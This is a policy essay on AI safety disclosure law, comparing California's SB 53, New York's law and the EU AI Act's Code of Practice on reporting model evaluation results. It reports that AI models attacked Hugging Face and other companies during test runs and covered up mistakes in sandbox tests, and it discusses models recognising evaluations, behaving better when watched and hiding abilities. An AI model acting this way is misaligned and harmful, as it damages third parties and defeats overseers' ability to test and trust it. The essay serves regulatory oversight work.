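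New York's law is still stronger than California's in two ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. More importantly, the new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. It might try to require that a "summary" of results state the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over transparency reports. Its rulemaking power under SB 53 lets it accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules.

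The limits of the New York office's rulemaking power are uncertain. A developer could object that a detailed rule adds duties the legislature chose not to impose, or that it violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that label. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

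OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with this label. Some guard against misalignment, in which the model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore violated SB 53.

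OpenAI had already conceded part of this in the system card, writing that its monitoring of internal use took place after the fact and would not be adequate for the safeguards report that such risks call for. But it argued that it did not need such a report. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, according to proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

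That defense depends on the claim that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that it lacked robust evaluations for this ability. The company also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That progress casts some doubt on the claim, although it does not prove long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, which the company had not clearly defined. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

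SB 53 enforces a standard that OpenAI wrote, so the Attorney General has to establish what OpenAI's sentence meant, and OpenAI is the best witness to its own intentions. If the law had named the safeguard, the Attorney General would only have had to check whether OpenAI had it in place. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, thought the sentence was unambiguous. If it was ambiguous, a court could borrow the contract-law rule that an unclear term is read against the party that wrote it. Otherwise, a developer would benefit from writing vaguely. But a framework is not a contract with the public, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting one.

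OpenAI announced its narrower reading in the system card for the model that the reading affected, and promised to make the framework clearer later. OpenAI had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days if the reading materially changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. Whether it was a change also depends on what the original sentence meant.

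Numerical thresholds narrow this kind of argument but don't end it. Gallagher describes how xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the state would still have had to argue about which models the threshold covered, even though the score was undisputed.

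The Hugging Face attack raised another question about the wording of OpenAI's framework. The company had pledged to halt development of a model that reached "Critical" cyber capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached that level. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed on a plain reading of the definition but said it could be disputed. The definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold and promised a technical report. The article calls the framework voluntary, which is true of its contents, but SB 53 already legally required OpenAI to follow it.

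California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but under laws that predate SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), which summarizes the complaint, lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance but none under SB 53.

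The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 lets it seek a penalty, while in this suit the Attorney General wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state can also argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair without first winning an argument about the Preparedness Framework, although the complaint does allege that the company broke its own policies.

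The suit also shows how little evidence SB 53 gives the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General served a subpoena in September and still has no answers to detailed questions about the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep sharing information with the state.

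### Frontier models below the computing threshold

Disputes about frameworks arise only if the law covers the model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York uses the same figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

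A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, but the main duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports and ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also concern frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a transparency report under SB 53, if that model was below the threshold. The company publishes long system cards anyway.

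SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more models because they refer to "foundation models", with no computing threshold. If an employee responsible for assessing these risks warned the Attorney General about a serious danger from a smaller model, the law would protect that employee from retaliation, but it would not require the company to publish anything about the danger.

The legislature seems to have assumed that computing power would identify frontier models. Its findings mention that models "behind the frontier" might one day require further legislation, but not that a model at the frontier might need less computing power than the threshold. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill also covered some models below the threshold.

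Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. The law counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the total for a model built on an older one may be higher than the developer's figure for the latest stage. Companies rarely publish either number, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If a developer releases a powerful model without a transparency report, the Attorney General may be unable to tell whether the law required one without obtaining the developer's records.

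California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It must consider whether developers could know before training begins that a model will be covered, and whether people outside the company could verify that it is. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely but would make both harder, since someone would have to test the model to learn whether the law applied. The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

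### California's November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended ending the reliance on standards that developers write for themselves. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, according to the announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release.

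Licensed private organizations would do the testing. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would change all four test cases. A developer could no longer avoid a dangerous result by omitting a test from its framework or running a weak one, because the testers would choose the procedure. It also could not easily withhold or lose a result that the testers had sent directly to the state.

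Several proposals would restore provisions that legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025, including mandatory independent audits starting in 2030 and protection for whistleblowers who work as contractors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the new plan would protect contractors and former employees and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would require the information itself, because developers would report a quantity rather than summarize their own assessment.

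Outside testers may be less independent if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommendations include having the state consider assigning auditors itself.

Gallagher had warned that an audit achieves little if the standard lacks substance, since an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it. Gallagher's model is financial accounting, where an expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised Newsom, and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out the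 technical methods.

State standards would still leave room for argument over wording, such as what "adequate elicitation" requires. But a developer accused of falling short could no longer respond that it had written the wording and knew what it meant.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, so opponents of those powers may also delay the disclosure rules. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January.

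## What does the EU AI Act require of evaluation results?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangers, keep the results on file, and hand them over if the AI Office asks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how thorough the tests should be and which results developers should send without being asked. California and New York leave the choice of tests to each developer's own framework.

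### Testing and record-keeping

Article 53 covers all general-purpose models except some open-source ones. In the current text on the European Commission's website, the developer must draw up technical documentation that includes "the results of its evaluation", keep it up to date, and provide it when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Keeping the documentation is closer to a process duty, because a developer can do it without anyone else reading it, while providing it on request is an information duty. If neither asks, a developer with complete, up-to-date documentation has done all that Article 53 requires of its evaluation results.

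Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. The EU rules could therefore cover some efficiently trained frontier models that SB 53 does not.

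The developer of such a model must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Article 55 thus contains an explicit duty to inquire, so a developer that never ran an obvious test cannot defend itself by saying it had no result to report.

However, the requirement to use standardized protocols can conflict with the requirement that they reflect the state of the art. A test usually becomes standard only after many people have used it, and by then researchers may have found a better one. A developer could run a well-known benchmark and claim to have followed a standardized protocol, and the AI Office could reply that the benchmark no longer reflected the state of the art.

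The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, it requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, "including evaluation results", along with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The results may come from public tests or other methods, so a developer cannot leave one out just because the test was its own. But the annex does not mention the number of attempts or the budget, and it does not explicitly require all results. The Commission could fill these gaps without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex as the technology develops.

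### A voluntary code that is hard to ignore

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplied much of the missing detail in July 2025. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories can rely on the Code until a European technical standard replaces it. The Code gives them less protection than a standard would, because meeting a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, while following the Code is, by its own terms, not conclusive evidence of compliance.

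A developer that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines, quoted by Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, suggest that it could do this with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also offer signatories more trust and warn other developers to expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

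Meta may therefore have to compare its practices with the Code, which it declined to sign. The Code is not law, so if Meta skipped one of the Code's measures, the Commission would still have to establish that Meta had broken the Act.

### The Model Report

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. Measures 7.2 to 7.7 cover the report's reasoning, evidence and delivery, and Measure 3.2 requires the tests that produce much of the evidence.

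| Part of the Code | What the developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3** | Run state-of-the-art evaluations | Duty to inquire |
| **Measure 7.2** | Justify accepting the model's risks | Information duty |
| **Measure 7.3** | Report all relevant results, the methods and sample transcripts | Information duty |
| **Measure 7.4** | Pass on available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why none took part | Information duty |
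| **Measure 7.5** | Report advances that change the wider risks, such as a new way to improve models | Information duty |
| **Measure 7.6** | Reassess the model and update the report when circumstances change | Process duty and duty to inquire |
| **Measure 7.7** | Deliver the report on time and without redactions | Information duty |

A token test is much less likely to satisfy Measure 3.2 than a simple order to run a test. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. The developer's elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve and must minimize the risk that the model hides its abilities. Testers need enough computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

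The developer must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it searched early and found nobody qualified or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. To use the second exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. Another part of the Code requires it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The AI Office should therefore be able to see what result would have shown that the model had reached that level. Zvi Mowshowitz could not find this kind of information in Anthropic's public account of its biological tests. A frank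 but unconvincing explanation might satisfy Measure 7.2 as a disclosure, but it could also show that the developer breached its separate commitment not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

Measure 7.3, the Code's central information duty, covers "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", whereas SB 53's public summaries cover only assessments under the developer's framework. If a second team used better tools to break into a company network, the developer could not easily exclude that result by calling it separate research. The developer must also describe how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across settings and, where possible, with human performance.

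The developer is the first to decide what is "relevant", which leaves some room for omissions. But a successful attack would be hard to dismiss as irrelevant, because cyber offense is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

The duty to report these results also appears to be strict, because Measure 7.3 does not qualify it. Elsewhere the Code requires only "best efforts" in gathering certain information after release, and details of serious incidents only to the best of the developer's knowledge. The Commission drew a similar inference from the position of the words "reasonable efforts" when it fined X.

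Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include a material change in the model's abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. If the developer causes the change itself, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

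Google had signed the Code, and its February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think looks like the kind of change that would call for an updated Model Report. The public has no right to see these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether Google made the update.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires. But the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. During that time, the developer needs to provide only an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The test results fall under Measure 7.3, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

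Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. New York dropped a comparable rule from its final law.

The public gets much less. A signatory must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive material. In *High-risk AI transparency?*, Söderlund (2025) uses "qualified transparency" to mean that a trusted expert body sees everything under a duty of confidentiality. Söderlund, who mainly discusses other high-risk AI systems, argues that the AI Act puts this idea into practice but doubts that the authorities can easily handle so much supervision. The arrangement solves much of the trade-secret problem, but everyone else depends on the regulator to read the material and act on it.

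### How much five transcripts can reveal

A test score may not show how a model behaved during the test. Measure 7.3 therefore requires developers to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, such as transcripts of the model working through a task. The AI Office can use these samples to check the developer's interpretation for itself.

Five samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but they will usually miss rare behavior. If a model does something worrying, such as covering up a mistake, in 2% of its transcripts, the chance that five random transcripts all look normal is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

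The number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one example is the smallest *n* for which:

1 − 0.98^*n* ≥ 0.95

The answer is 149. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Share of transcripts with the behavior | Chance that five samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

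Five random transcripts have at least a 95% chance of showing the behavior only if it appears in about 45% of transcripts or more. At the 39% rate that Anthropic found for Claude Mythos 5 in its sandbox tests, the chance is about 92%. At the 3.1% rate for Mythos 5.2, it is about 15%. As developers make bad behavior rarer, a sample of fixed size becomes less likely to include it.

These figures are for a single evaluation and assume that the samples are random and that the reader recognizes the behavior. If the same behavior appeared in 2% of transcripts in each of 30 evaluations, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 150 samples showed it. But a dangerous behavior may appear in only one kind of test.

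The developer must also hand over any transcript that materially affects how someone understands a systemic risk. If its staff have noticed the model covering up mistakes, the developer cannot leave those transcripts out just because the random sample missed them. The random samples matter most when the developer has overlooked or hidden a problem.

The AI Office's power to request more samples is therefore important. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples on request. The Code gives no figure, but the AI Office can calculate one for any rate that worries it. Requesting 149 transcripts instead of five would raise the chance of finding the behavior that occurs in 2% of transcripts from 10% to 95%. The power may also discourage concealment, because a developer that submits five clean transcripts does not know whether the AI Office will ask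 for hundreds more.

Someone still has to read the transcripts, which can be very long for long tasks. Christoph describes the unit that supervises these models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### The four test cases in the EU

The four imaginary developers fare differently in the EU than in California, because the duty to test does not depend on what they promised.

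| Case | Under the Act alone | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing test** | Breach if state-of-the-art testing would have included network attacks | Breach, because signatories must evaluate cyber risks |
| **Weak test** | Breach if the test fell short of the state of the art | Breach if a relevant attacker could have drawn more out of the model |
| **Withheld result** | Breach if the technical documentation omits the result | Breach, because the Model Report omits a relevant result |
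| **Lost result** | Breach if the technical documentation omits the result | Breach, even though the loss was a mistake |

The first two rows show the main difference from SB 53. In the EU, a company that failed to test its model would be in breach even if its framework was vague. It could argue about what the state of the art required, but not very convincingly about network attacks, for which tests are already common.

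A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine a developer for infringing the Act, and the Commission only has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. To fine a signatory for withholding a result from its Model Report, the Commission would have to link the omission to an infringement of Article 53 or 55, or to a false answer the developer had given.

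Fines also require the developer to have acted intentionally or negligently. This matters most when a result is lost through a clerical error. The duty looks strict, because the documentation is incomplete however careful the staff were, but a developer with a sound system and one such error has a good argument against a fine. The Commission could still tell it to correct the file. Requiring fault for the fine but not for the breach seems fairer to the careful developer than SB 53, where a court can only make the penalty small.

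### How much detail is enough?

A developer cannot tell from a list of required contents how much it has to write about each item. The same problem arises in another part of the Model Report, the model specification, where a developer describes how it intends the model to behave. The Code requires the developer to specify the model's principles but sets no level of detail. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, proposed one in March 2026.

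Chan argues that the specification should include every detail that could significantly affect the model's risks, because it helps the AI Office judge whether the developer's safeguards suit those risks. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons doesn't make clear whether the model may give general facts about them, so the developer should specify this. A rule that prohibits even general information could be detailed enough in one sentence.

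The same reasoning can also shorten a report. Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's specification. The developer would have to explain only how the model should handle the conflicts that matter for systemic risk.

For evaluation results, this approach would require only the details that could significantly change the AI Office's view of the danger. Suppose a model failed to break into a network in ten attempts, each with a budget of $5. If a realistic attacker would spend $500, the report would have to include the budget, because failures at $5 may not show that the model would fail at $500.

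The Code supports this argument at least as well for evaluation results, though Chan does not apply it to them. Measure 7.3 calls for the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". One of the Code's opening principles also favors "purposive interpretation", because AI develops too quickly for a literal reading to keep up. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly from purpose when it required Austria's postal company to name the recipients of a customer's data.

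The main objection to a test of significance is that developers need to know their duties before they file a report. They would have no checklist, and after a serious incident almost any missing detail can look significant. The Code's principle that detail should be proportionate to the risk is reasonable, but a developer can't tell from it whether to include the budget for each attempt. A cautious developer might respond by sending thousands of pages, which would make the important results harder to find.

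The objection is weaker as long as the AI Office responds to an omission with a question rather than a fine. Chan suggests that if the Office suspects an omission from a specification, it should ask the developer whether the omission was deliberate. Measure 7.3 also lists minimum contents, and a developer that could not reasonably have known that a detail mattered was probably not negligent.

Chan's approach is therefore a good guide to what the AI Office should ask for. It is a weaker basis for fining a developer for omitting a detail that nobody mentioned, especially if the developer never signed the Code. Once the AI Office has asked in writing for the budget of each attempt, the developer knows what it has to provide.

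### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The European Commission's most important power over evaluation results comes from Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify what information is required, so officials could miss a second team's tests if they do not know about them. They could avoid this by asking for every evaluation of network attacks, whichever team ran it.

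The developer must supply what the Commission requests, and it risks a fine if the answer is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". Because this includes incomplete answers, a developer can be fined for what it leaves out, whereas the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that a rule against misleading statements did not cover pure silence. A developer that answers a question about network attacks without mentioning the successful one has given an incomplete answer, even if every sentence is true.

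If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 92* allows the office to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The law firm CMS reported that a draft of the detailed rules extended this access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that host the model. Direct testing is particularly useful when the developer has run only a weak test or none at all.

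Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives the maximum for these refusals as 1%. A developer therefore cannot count on a smaller fine if it hides a bad result instead of disclosing it. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

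The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. The dialogues began before August 2026, and the AI Office said it would continue and perhaps intensify them.

This is a sensible way to decide what a developer should report while testing methods are changing. It also partly answers the complaint about unclear duties, because a developer can ask what it must report. But Article 91's rules apply to formal requests, so it is less clear whether the Commission could fine a developer for an incomplete answer in an informal meeting. Cruise's meetings with regulators showed how easily the two sides can leave with different ideas of what was said. A written request after an important meeting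 would reduce that risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to reply.

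Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. The first concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Only the first set bears directly on evaluation results. The Commission did not publish its questions, so it is unclear whether it asked for the results themselves or only for how the evaluations were arranged.

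The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. Both had admitted that their software made unplanned attacks on other companies during test runs. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, and noted that a request does not establish a violation.

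One of those attacks had already raised doubts about how much the AI Office learns from developers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, while California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident. The attack came shortly before the Commission could enforce any of these requirements on signatories.

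The AI Office can get information from sources other than developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. A whistleblower may be the most likely source of a withheld result, since an employee can know about a test that isn't in any document the developer has handed over.

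As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a finding of infringement or a compulsory evaluation of any general-purpose model. The AI Office's dialogues with developers and their replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have satisfied the office or whether it has not yet pressed them for their results.

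## Can a law require evaluation results that it cannot list in advance?

When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, no AI model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's earlier network test, but one did so the following April. If the statute had listed the test results that developers must report, the list would have been out of date within months.

A disclosure law can require evaluation results, and not only a process, even when nobody can name those results in advance. It can describe them by their importance or by the danger they concern, and it can require an outside party to look for them.

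### Why the important results are hard to list

Legislators can struggle to describe even an event that has just happened. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make companies report serious AI incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

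Tests also become too easy. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it no longer distinguishes between strong models once they score near its maximum. OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3 included a virology test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

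SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not hidden anything. But a reader of the report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. If a statute had named the easier version, developers could have kept complying with the statute long after results on that version stopped being very informative.

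A score also depends on elicitation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn against reporting results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developer can publish an accurate result that poorly predicts how the model behaves outside tests.

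### One ability, two truthful reports

Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 10% of its attempts. One developer reports that the model fails nine times out of ten. Another gives the same model ten attempts and reports whether any of them worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

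Both developers accurately describe the same ability. More generally, if *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate in one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

Which figure matters depends on the danger. An attacker trying to enter a network can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, so the figure for repeated attempts is more relevant, unless the failures alert the defenders. Someone who asks ten times for a laboratory procedure may get one correct answer and nine wrong ones, with no way to tell which one is correct. The figure for a single attempt is then a better measure of the danger. A statute that required the same figure for every test would often require the wrong one.

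A reader cannot always calculate a model's score over ten attempts from its single-attempt score. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one model might have a 10% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same ten tasks and none of the others. Both average 10% in single attempts. With ten attempts at every task, the first model will solve about 65 tasks and the second will still solve ten. To tell the two models apart, a reader needs the results for each task.

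Ten failures in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would fail ten in a row about 5% of the time. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report that "the model failed every attempt" unless it also gives the number of attempts.

### Rules, standards and management

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) uses economics to explain when lawmakers should spell out a duty in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they make more sense when similar situations come up often. Standards are better suited to situations that are rare and varied.

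Only a handful of companies release frontier AI models, and each model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Kaplow's analysis therefore mostly supports a standard such as "all material results" over a list of tests.

The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between requiring information and requiring a process, so a law can require information through a standard. American securities law already does. Item 303, the disclosure rule in the *Macquarie* case, requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to be material, without listing those trends in advance. The difficulty of listing AI test results is therefore a good argument against a list, but a much weaker argument for requiring a process instead of the results.

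A standard does leave developers less certain about what they must disclose. In Kaplow's account, court decisions can reduce this uncertainty over time, because each one makes the standard's requirements a little clearer. That will happen slowly, if at all, when a single office enforces the law and settles most questions in confidential talks. The office could help by publishing anonymized examples of results it considered material.

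The best theoretical case for process duties is Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguish laws by the stage at which the government steps in. It can require a particular technology, set a target for the outcome, or make companies analyze their own risks and plan how to control them. Food-safety rules often take the last approach, requiring a processing plant to work out where contamination could enter, set limits at those points and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this kind of regulation when companies differ a lot and the government cannot easily measure the outcome it cares about.

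Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, so regulators should require companies to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight.

That is persuasive for AI in general, which includes everything from hiring software to medical devices, but less so for the companies that SB 53 covers. These companies are few, make similar products, and worry about many of the same dangers. Reed and colleagues studied reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which used some version of the same virology test. Regulators could therefore prescribe more for these companies than for the whole economy.

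It is hard to measure the risk of a catastrophe, or to prove that a developer has found every dangerous ability, but once a result is on file, anyone with the file and the report can check whether the result was included. Coglianese and Lazer's argument therefore supports a process duty for finding dangers far better than it supports one for reporting them.

Critics object that management-based regulation lets companies set the standard that the government then enforces. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs said that "the companies write their own rules". This criticism is mostly fair under SB 53, since no official has to approve a company's framework. But it applies to management-based regulation without a strong regulator, and Coglianese and Crum recommend having one.

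### Five ways to require a result without naming it

A law can use at least five techniques to require results that nobody can name beforehand. The table applies them to the four imaginary developers and shows what a regulator could learn from each technique.

| Technique | Missing test | Weak test | Withheld result | Lost result | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting template** | Visible if a heading covers the danger | Visible | Breach if the template covers all runs, but hidden | Breach if the template covers all runs, but hidden | Describe a poor test in full |
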